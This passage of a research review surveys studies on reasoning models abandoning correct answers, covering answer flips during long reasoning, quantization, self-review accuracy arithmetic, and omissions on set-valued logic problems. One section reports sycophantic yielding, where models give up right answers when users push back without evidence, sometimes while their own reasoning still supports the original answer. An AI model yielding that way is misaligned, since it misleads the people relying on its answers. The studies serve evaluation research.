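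Negative flips are cases where a model reaches a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one. In 54 of 80 randomly chosen negative flips checked by hand (67.5%), DeepSeek-R1-32B explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake applying it. In the other 10, its reasoning became repetitive and ended in a wrong answer for no clear reason.

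The competition problem on which the model changed its answer from 220 to 198 belongs to the largest group. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report that the model reached 220 by a standard counting argument, then abandoned it while rechecking the boundary cases. The study quotes only a few sentences of the trace and does not reproduce the problem, so readers can't see where the second count went wrong.

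The added "Wait" might cause some of these flips. To test this, the researchers examined 312 traces in which DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without it. Beyond 10,000 tokens, they report 1.31 negative flips for every positive one in these traces, compared with 1.42 when "Wait" was added. If those ratios are sound, the added word explains little of the effect.

We don't know how far the result applies to today's leading models. Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested only open models and warn that proprietary ones may behave differently. Most later studies of forced answers also use open models, many of them small. Forcing an answer requires editing the model's reasoning trace, which outsiders can't do when the developer returns only a summary of it.

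### A passing answer or a conclusion?

A model has abandoned a conclusion only if it had reason to hold it, such as a finished derivation.

Datta and colleagues show how much forced answers fluctuate. They define a transient answer flip as a change that lasts at most three sentences before the model returns to its earlier answer. In their example, a model answers C, briefly switches to B, returns to C and later settles on D. If B were correct, a study that counted every appearance of the right answer would record a reversal, even though the model never settled on B.

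To separate brief flips from lasting switches, they accept a new answer only after the model has given it at several steps in a row. This removes most of the changes:

| Model and task | Transient flips per trace | All answer changes | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, numeric answers | 3.4 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
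| Qwen3-30B, numeric answers | 3.8 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (high effort), numeric answers | 5.8 | 13.0 | 2.4 |

The models hardly ever changed their answers when choosing a software tool. The definition of a transient flip ignores whether either answer is right, so these figures measure how unstable the answers are, not how often models abandon a correct one. They do show that a single correct forced answer is weak evidence that the model has reached a conclusion.

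*Thinking Past the Answer* counts a case as harmful if any forced answer along the trace was right and the final one was wrong. By this count, Qwen3 lost a correct answer on 22.1% of GPQA questions and 33.3% of 2025 AIME problems. For InternS1, another open model, the figures were 20.3% and 33.3%. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's traces on them averaged 125 steps, with an answer forced after each step. A model that switches among four options for that long will probably land on the right one at some point.

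The researchers reply that luck should produce more harmful cases on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. In their tests on questions with images, harmful cases occurred in 11% of the solved multiple-choice questions and 24% of the open ones. This is evidence against luck, but the two groups contained different questions, and the open ones may have been harder. Blind luck is a poor explanation for the AIME results because the answers are whole numbers up to 999. But the right number could have been one of several candidates the model was still considering.

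A judge model also classified 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests. The models usually went wrong through faulty logic or by misreading the picture. Arithmetic was not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. In one trace, a model correctly counted six, then wrongly stated that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. Its later arithmetic was consistent with that false observation.

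*TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs), uses a stricter standard. It counts a model as having found the correct solution only if the trace reaches the answer, or most of it, and supports it with an observation or a computation. Even models that met this standard usually did not adopt the solution. They returned to a wrong belief they had formed in the first few steps, and tended to invent evidence for it.

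This is better evidence that models abandon results they had reason to keep, at least on visual puzzles. It also suggests a different cause from the 220 case, where DeepSeek-R1-32B doubted its first answer too much. The models in *TuringSpace* didn't doubt theirs enough, so a tendency to change answers can't explain both failures.

### Reversals in compressed models

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects reasoning. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark into four groups: overthinking, in which the model abandons a correct answer; logical errors; arithmetic errors; and formatting or other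 errors. They first adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.

| Version of the model | Wrong answers | Overthinking errors | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 4-bit weights and activations (FlatQuant) | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 265 | 139 | 52% |

GPTQ, another 3-bit method, produced only 39 overthinking errors, so the damage depends on the compression method as well as the number of bits.

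The category includes any trace in which the correct solution appears but does not become the final answer, whether the model reverses itself or keeps opening new lines of thought and never finishes. Under 3-bit AWQ, the average trace also grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens, so the right answer had far more chances to appear by accident. Some of the rise from 19 to 139 may therefore come from passing mentions.

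At full precision, the 19 errors amount to 3.8% of the problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested the same small model on the harder levels of the same benchmark by forcing it to answer partway through its reasoning. They found that 3.4% of traces were right at an early check and wrong at the end. Two different methods thus give similar rates, with this model losing a correct answer on roughly one problem in 30.

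Lotfi and colleagues ran the full and compressed models on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities. The probabilities differed most where the full model was already uncertain. The tokens with the largest differences included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", while the probabilities of mathematical symbols hardly changed. The researchers suggest that compression adds noise, which matters most where the model is uncertain and sometimes makes it start an unnecessary new line of reasoning.

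They tested this by lowering the probability of 50 such hesitation words throughout the trace. In the 3-bit AWQ model, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194. Lowering the probability of 50 random tokens had no such effect, and raising the probability of the hesitation words lengthened traces and reduced accuracy. Hesitation words therefore contribute to failure in this compressed model. The change applied to the whole trace, so it may also have prevented errors that came before any correct answer.

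### Does training teach models to second-guess themselves?

A common explanation for reversals is that training has made models too ready to correct themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces. Depending on the benchmark, self-correction appeared in about 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3% to 15% of the ordinary models'. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 25% to 85% of the reasoning models' responses and 4% to 28% of the ordinary models'. In a separate test at 32 billion parameters, the self-correction rates were 61.3% for reasoning models and 11.3% for ordinary ones.

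But the text-only models were right 12.4 percentage points more often when they corrected themselves than when they did not. To rule out differences between questions as the explanation, Nyandwi and colleagues also had the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without it.

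Zhou, Ling and colleagues report the opposite. Among their 312 long traces, those with phrases such as "actually" or "let me reconsider" were 12% less accurate. But they compare traces from different problems, and harder problems would produce both more reconsidering and more mistakes. Comparing traces within the same problem is fairer, though it still doesn't prove that self-correction helps, as Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o also had the correct answer while labelling, which could have made it more likely to call a change a correction when the change led to that answer.

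Reinforcement learning could strengthen models' habit of correcting themselves, but it is not the only source. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3, an open model, before reinforcement learning, when both had learned only from worked examples. The version trained on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version.

A reward for correct final answers favours rechecking only if rechecking rescues more answers than it ruins. For example, if rechecking fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones, it gains ten answers and loses 1.5 on 100 hard problems where half the first answers were correct. On 100 easy problems with 95 correct first answers, it gains one and loses almost three. A habit that helps on hard training problems can therefore do harm on easy ones, even though the model rechecks in the same way on both.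 This fits Zhou, Ling and colleagues' report that negative flips began to outnumber positive ones at 2,000 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and at 8,000 on the hardest, although the problem with their AIME counts makes that pattern uncertain too.

The training explanation is plausible, but it explains only why reasoning models reconsider so often, not why they sometimes reject a correct answer when they do.

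### Do models know when to stop?

Another possible explanation is that models can't tell when they have finished. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) describes a model that derived the right answer in 500 tokens and then produced another 452.

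Reasoning models' internal activity contains some of the information needed to decide when to stop. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports evidence that this activity encodes whether the model's answer is correct, but that the model makes poor use of this information when checking itself. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen3-4B's internal activity whether its current answer would be its final one. Stopping on that signal saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The classifier detects only that an answer has settled, so the answer may still be wrong.

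Even a perfect forecast of whether the model will end up right would not say when to stop, as Zhou, Rong and Lin prove. The decision depends on a difference:

gain from stopping = P(right if it answers now) − P(right if it continues)

A forecast of whether a reasoning trace will end in the right answer is not enough to decide whether to stop the model early. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer, but answering now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping would raise accuracy by 25 points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second, although the forecast is the same for both. Tracking the forecast over time doesn't help either. An accurate forecast already accounts for any tendency to abandon correct answers, so it will not drift downwards as a warning.

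A model that keeps reasoning after it has found an answer can reverse itself, but most of the extra reasoning does no harm. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reflection mostly confirms the first answer. They also suggest that a model may reverse itself when its reasoning produces a different answer from the one it favoured at the outset. That would fit the puzzles in *TuringSpace*, where the models' early belief was wrong but they usually settled on it anyway.

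### Do long traces cause errors or mark hard problems?

Long traces tend to contain more wrong answers than short ones, but length may not be the cause, since hard problems both take longer and produce more errors. *Know When to Stop* (2026) partly allows for this by comparing traces of similar length that Nemotron-4B, a small model, wrote on AIME problems. The wrong ones contained more repeated calculation and self-contradiction. However, traces of similar length can still come from problems of different difficulty, and an error may lead to the repeated calculation rather than result from it. The link between length and error also isn't universal. On *HyperLogic*, Claude Opus 5's wrong answers came with shorter traces.

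Zhou, Rong and Lin give the strongest version of the rival view. Researchers often plot accuracy at each length among the traces that are still running, and this accuracy can fall without any answer changing. Suppose three of four traces have the right answer, and two of those three then finish. One of the remaining two is right, so accuracy among running traces drops from 75% to 50%.

They separated this effect from real changes by following the same traces over time. These are the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500, in percentage points:

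| Model | Accuracy among running traces | Due to changed answers | Due to traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |

Accuracy fell in all four models, yet the traces still running were improving. Two other models showed the same improvement. When the researchers extended one model's limit to 16,384 tokens, the estimate for changed answers was still positive, but too uncertain to rule out a small decline.

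This explains why accuracy falls as natural traces get longer, including in the 312 long traces that Zhou, Ling and colleagues examined. It does not explain the fall in their main test, because both models answered the same 60 problems at every budget. Unless that fall was chance, the larger budgets caused it, but it was only about half a problem for one model and one problem for the other.

Some real reversals remain once this effect is removed. Zhou, Rong and Lin selected 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a correct forced answer, regardless of how the trace had ended, and sampled four new continuations from each. The continuations were wrong 3.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.2%). Because every starting answer was correct, continuing could not improve it, so the figure measures how often the model loses a correct answer, not whether thinking helps on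 balance.

The losses came mostly from a few problems. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, new continuations kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, against 98.0% elsewhere. If reversals happened at random, these two rates should have been similar. Something about particular problems repeatedly leads this model to abandon the right answer, though on some of them it may never have had high confidence in that answer.

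An ideal rule that stopped each trace at its best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 in the 7-billion one, or two more correct answers in each test set. The same kind of rule in *Thinking Past the Answer* gained 22 points for Qwen3 on GPQA and 33 on AIME. Harder problems probably don't explain all of that difference, because Zhou, Rong and Lin found a reversal rate of only 3.8% on OlympiadBench, where their model got fewer than half the problems right. They checked for an early correct answer at no more than four points in each trace, while *Thinking Past the Answer* checked after every line, often hundreds of times, and so had many more chances to find a correct answer that appeared only briefly.

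### What a causal test needs

To show that self-doubt causes reversals, researchers have to change only the doubt. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how to change one part of a trace in this way. It kept the correct steps, which led to the right answer, and replaced only the last sentence with one that stated a wrong answer. The main model tested gave that wrong answer in 63% of trials.

At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had made an error and naming a wrong answer as the correct one. When forced to answer at once, the model gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When allowed to continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Doubt alone therefore had almost no lasting effect on this model's accuracy, and an answer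 forced just after a moment of doubt can reflect a reversal that the model was about to undo.

But the planted doubt came without an argument. In the 220 case, the model had a specific reason for doubt, a possible overcount, which may be harder to dismiss. A fuller test could start from traces like that one, at a point where the model has finished a derivation and kept its answer for several steps. Researchers would have the model continue many copies of each trace, some unchanged, some with a specific but mistaken objection added, some with a neutral sentence of the same length added, and some with hesitation words suppressed from that point on. If doubt causes reversals, the model should abandon the right answer more often after the objection than after the neutral sentence, and least often when hesitation words are suppressed.

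Applying the same treatment to traces that hold a wrong answer would show whether doubt does more harm than good, because an objection that makes a model abandon three right answers in a hundred may lead it to correct more wrong ones. Researchers would also need several problems at each level of difficulty, since a handful of problems produced so many of the small model's reversals. Anyone can run this experiment on an open model. For commercial models that return only a summary of their reasoning, the developers would have to run it or give outsiders access to the full trace.

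## What happens to a correct answer when a model is asked to check it or is challenged?

When a model reconsiders an answer, it can correct a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the previous section, models did this unprompted while reasoning. They also do it when someone asks them to check a finished answer or disputes it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. When it reviews its answers, it repairs a wrong one with probability *r* and breaks a right one with probability *b*. Then:

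change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *b*

A model can lose accuracy by revising its answers even if it is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For example, a model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right might then correct 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 5% of its right ones. It would gain 30 right answers and lose 45, so its accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.5%.

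Review raises accuracy only if *b* is below *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. For a model that repairs 30% of its errors, the limit falls quickly as the model improves:

| Right before review | Highest *b* at which review breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and notes that at 95% accuracy, a model that fixes every wrong answer still becomes less accurate overall if it breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that repairs also get harder as models improve, because stronger models make fewer but deeper errors.

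*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates in open models. The tests included BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model and test | Right at first (*p*) | Repaired (*r*) | Broken (*b*) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
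| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. Olmo corrected fewer of its errors but gained accuracy because it changed few right answers to wrong ones. Across 29 models and three tests, review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-test combinations.

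Checking probably doesn't explain all of the smaller Llama's gain. Its first score of 17.4% is very low for such a model on grade-school problems. The model may have answered with little working the first time and solved the problems properly only on the second attempt.

The rates also depend on how the request is worded. Zhang gave 11 models five different requests to review the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch led models to change more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

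Studies that report only the accuracy before and after a review don't show how often the model changed right answers to wrong ones or how often it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers, and later work often cites this as evidence that models can't correct themselves. As Reitich points out, GPT-4 could have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 and corrected all nine of its original errors.

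### Where checking helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review their answers without any new information. One task was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Others came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The study's counts of changed answers give these rates for two of the models:

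| Task | Model | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 points |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 points |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 points |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | +1.1 points |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 points |
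| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 points |

A SAT solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model only has to go through the clauses one by one. A correct solution passes every check, so checking gives no reason to change it. Review can therefore help even a model that starts at 97% accuracy.

The multiple-choice results are different. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers on HLE to wrong ones, yet its score still rose 2.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so changing them doesn't mean the model abandoned a result it had worked out. All four multiple-choice score changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

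The effect of review also varied by task within BBEH. Averaged over the five models, review raised scores by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles solved by elimination) and 10.1 on counting objects, but lowered them by 4.3 points on recommending films. Stav and colleagues had two judge models rate each task for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Gains were larger on tasks with higher ratings on either scale. Zebra puzzles were rated fairly low for ease of verification but highest of all the tasks for reasoning.

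That pattern could have another explanation. On BBEH's short-answer tasks, the first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", so the review may have been its first chance to reason at length. To separate the effect of checking from that of a second attempt, researchers would need a control in which the model answers the question again from scratch, with as much room to reason as in the review.

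### Why models can both keep errors and lose right answers

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well video models predict from a short clip whether a dangerous event, such as a car crash, will follow. It reports that self-correction lowered accuracy by 15 to 26 points. In some traces, the model replaced a correct first judgement with speculation.

But nobody asked these models to review their answers. Luo and colleagues compared traces containing words such as "wait" or "actually" with traces that lacked them. The two groups came from different videos, so a difference in difficulty could explain the gap, as it could for Zhou, Ling and colleagues' long traces.

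Their summary score is also flawed because it multiplies each group's F1 by the group's share of the answers before subtracting. If 30% of answers contain such phrases and both groups have an F1 of 0.6, the score is −0.24, even though the groups did equally well. The reported scores range from −0.21 to −0.45, so they are weak evidence that self-correction did harm.

In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, a model that kept its wrong answers. They asked QwQ 32B, a 2025 reasoning model, to judge 768 of its own flawed solutions to puzzles on subjects such as seating plans and family relations. It approved 67.7% of them, flagged 17.3% as flawed, and ran out of tokens on the rest.

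QwQ flagged 44.1% of the flawed solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written, but a smaller share of its own. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards its own reasoning. The comparison is not quite fair, because QwQ had failed all the puzzles behind its own flawed solutions but could probably have solved some of those that DeepSeek-R1 failed.

These findings are compatible because *r* applies to wrong answers and *b* to right ones. The *RiddleBench* test suggests that *r* was low for this model, but it didn't measure *b* because it included only wrong answers. A model can overlook most of its errors and still break some of its right answers. The fewer errors it repairs, the fewer right answers it can break before its overall accuracy falls.

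A model also repairs or breaks an answer in two steps, first objecting to it and then revising it. Tanveer (2026) measured these steps separately in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, reviewed all its solutions, and revised each one it rejected.

| First answer | Rejected in review | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Kept |
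|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 wrong | 41 | 9 | 23 (a different wrong answer) | 9 |
| 52 right | 18 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

QwQ rarely objected to its errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite objected to most of its errors and a third of its right answers, but most of the right answers survived because it did not act on its objections. It corrected 19% of its wrong answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by six points, which could be chance. At the same rates, a starting accuracy of 90% would have fallen by about three points.

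Unprompted checks can produce similar rates. On Chinese picture puzzles in *AhaPro* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong answers during its reasoning and abandoned 6 of 101 right ones.

A reviewer from a different model family did better on the same olympiad solutions. It rejected only one right answer, and its objections led to 12 corrected answers and no new errors. Tanveer showed each reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of a solution, which may have caused some mistaken objections, but both reviewers saw the same excerpts. The study tested only one pair of models on each side of the comparison, so it can't establish that outside reviewers are better in general.

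### When a user disagrees

A user's challenge includes an opinion, and sometimes evidence, that a simple request to check the answer does not. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model gives up a right answer when the user objects without evidence, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving evidence for the right one. Unsupported yielding is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user.

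To measure yielding, the researchers named a wrong answer and asked the model whether it was sure. To measure updating, they supplied a true reference note, either presented simply as a note or phrased as the user's own belief. These are averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Yielded without evidence | Updated on a note | Updated on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
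| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A model can have a high updating rate without weighing evidence. The notes were always true, so a model that adopted whatever it read last would score 100% on updating, and it would score the same on yielding. The two Llama models yielded more often than they updated. Only Qwen3-8B changed its answer much more often with evidence than without. A test that also included false evidence would show how well it distinguishes true evidence from false.

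Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure, using pairs of replies with one marked as better. On a fact-checking dataset, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 32.9 points, but it also lowered its updating on a note by 53.7 points and on a user's claim by 48.9. Training for updating alone could raise both updating and yielding. On numerical problems, it raised the same model's updating on a note by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

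The conflict between resisting pressure and updating is common but not inevitable. Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those 12 at least one of the two measures of updating also fell, sometimes only slightly. On questions about little-known people and things, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 41.9 points while its updating rose. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training and yielded more afterwards. Training on both kinds of example together reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

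This may be because the two behaviours share some parts of the network. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour. On one dataset, between 32 and 45 of them were the same, depending on the model. Some overlap is expected because both behaviours involve changing an answer after a second message. All four models are small, and the overlap may be smaller in larger ones.

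### When the trace stays right and the answer changes

A reasoning model can also change its answer under pressure from a user while its reasoning still supports the original answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged them eight times. Some challenges only expressed doubt, others appealed to experts or suggested a wrong answer, and none offered new evidence.

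In every round, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and whether the conclusion in the trace was right. A judge model extracted that conclusion without seeing the question or the correct answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C on a question about tonsils. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model again concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but it gave D in its reply.

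A flip rate, the share of right answers that turn wrong, counts this case in the same way as one where the reasoning fails too. Li, Krishnan and Padman therefore looked at the first round in which each right answer turned wrong and checked whether the trace was still right. Users can switch Qwen3-32B's thinking on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

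| Questions | Thinking | Answers that turned wrong | Trace still right | Trace wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 (51%) | 33 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 (13%) | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (15%) | 70 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The researchers conclude that thinking creates the gap between trace and answer, but the counts are more favorable to thinking than that suggests. On general knowledge, thinking cut failures with a wrong or unclear trace from 156 to 33, while failures with a right trace rose only from 23 to 34. The share of failures with a right trace went up mostly because the other failures became rarer.

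The flip rate shows that thinking helped, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure that remained. In about half of the remaining failures, the model had already reached the right answer in its trace, so better reasoning would not have helped.

There is less evidence from other models. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons separately before it replies, and its trace was still correct in 9 of 17 flips on MMLU-Pro and 12 of 14 on general knowledge. For Gemma-4-31B, run with its thinking mode off so that it reasoned within the reply, the figures were 2 of 9 and 4 of 21. The gap may therefore depend on having a separate trace. It was also smaller for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, at 8 of 25 flips, perhaps because the answer to an arithmetic problem is the last step of the working.

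Errors by the judge could produce an apparent gap between the traces and the final answers, so the researchers had GPT-4o reread 100 traces that the judge had marked as right despite a wrong final answer. GPT-4o extracted the same conclusion from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. Most of these traces therefore did reach the right answer, though some were less definite than the judge's label implies.

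In 84% of the cases where Qwen3-32B's trace was right but its final answer was wrong, the option it was most likely to name immediately after the trace was the correct one. The model seems to make the error while writing its reply, although the study does not establish how. The mismatch between trace and answer is also a reason to be cautious about treating a trace as the cause of the answer that follows it.

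Having the model rewrite its reply to match the trace made the results worse. On the general-knowledge questions, rewriting harmed the answer in 56% of the cases where it was applied and corrected it in only 13%. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute this to the traces, which discuss the user's wrong option as well as the right one.

### When the steps and the stated answer conflict

Models can also go wrong in the other direction, by trusting a stated answer over the steps that come before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, the main model, Qwen 2.5-3B, did this on 63% of grade-school problems whose correct working ended in a wrong answer. The rate varied enormously between models:

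| Model | Parameters | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7 billion | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some models were given a more forceful version of the wrong ending. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the more forceful version in every trial and the plainer one in 59%. Larger Qwen 2.5 models followed the plainer ending less often, in 6% of trials at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion.

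Factors other than size also affect how often a model follows the plainer ending. Phi-4 followed it much more often than the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B followed it in 98% of trials, although it was trained on traces from a much stronger reasoning model.

The smaller models could make some use of the steps. In a separate test, Qwen 2.5-3B found the right answer in 58% of trials when given the steps without a stated answer, and in only 6% when given the question alone. A correct stated answer could also make up for wrong steps. Qwen3-8B was correct 98.7% of the time when given wrong steps followed by the right answer, compared with 35.3% when given right steps followed by a wrong answer.

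The position of the stated answer also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of trials when it came at the end of the working, but in only 2% when it was in a header before the question. So the model was not just repeating any answer it found in the text.

These models had to answer directly from finished working, but Zhou, Rong and Lin's small model nearly always recovered from a planted wrong answer when it could continue reasoning. The risk is probably greatest when a system gives one model's finished working to another and asks only for the answer.

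## How often do models leave out valid cases?

When a question has several right answers and only a complete list counts as correct, a model can find nearly all of them and still score badly. Suppose a puzzle has 12 valid cases and a model finds each one independently with probability 0.95. It lists 11.4 cases on average, but its chance of listing all 12 is 0.95^12, or 54%. With four valid cases the chance would be 81%, and with 24 it would be 29%.

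A low score on sets is therefore not yet evidence that a model tends to omit. A second model might find all 12 valid cases every time but wrongly accept each of 12 tempting invalid ones with probability 0.05. It would also score 54%, although its lists would be too long. Comparing recall with precision tells the two models apart. For any one list:

recall ÷ precision = number of members given ÷ number of true members

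A result below 1 means that the list is too short, and a result above 1 means that it is too long.

### Logic problems with answers from a solver

*HyperLogic* measures most directly how often models leave out valid cases in structured reasoning tasks. Undergraduates who had studied logic wrote 228 short problems on topics such as course selection, travel plans and security alerts. AI agents then made the problems harder by adding branches, misleading premises, alternative names for the same person, and questions about what would follow if one fact changed. The agents never produced answers, so the problems could be too hard for them to solve.

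HyperLogic-Base is a set of 195 items. Each has a background of about 3,300 Chinese characters and, on average, 4.7 sub-questions. Some sub-questions ask for every possible case or for the number of cases, and others ask whether something is possible, necessary or uniquely determined.

The answers come from a separate process, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated every finished item into a formal model. This formal model lists the unknowns, the values each can take and the rules that connect them. A logic solver then worked out the answers. For the roster puzzle, the unknowns would be the three people's shifts, and the rules would be that all shifts differ and that Ana's is not shift 1. The solver would return the four valid rosters.

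A bad translation could bias the results. If it leaves out a rule, the solver admits too many cases, and a model with the right answer appears to omit some. If it adds a rule that isn't in the text, the same model appears to include too many. To find both kinds of error, the researchers checked whether any admitted case broke a rule in the text, then removed rules one at a time to see whether any had excluded a case that the text allows.

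A human expert then reviewed both translations. Even when the two translations had first produced the same answer, both needed correction 27.0% of the time. Some shared misreadings may remain, and these would favour GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which translated the test as well as taking it.

Seven models answered the items three times each, without tools and at their highest reasoning settings. A judge model, whose labels are themselves open to error, then sorted the wrong answers into nine categories. The last three columns below show how the errors divide between omission and over-inclusion:

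| Model | Items fully right | Sub-questions right | Omission, share of errors | Over-inclusion, share of errors | Omissions per over-inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 92.6% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 88.9% | 41.7% | 11.8% | 3.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 81.6% | 49.7% | 13.8% | 3.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 82.9% | 44.6% | 16.2% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 81.2% | 44.4% | 18.4% | 2.4 |
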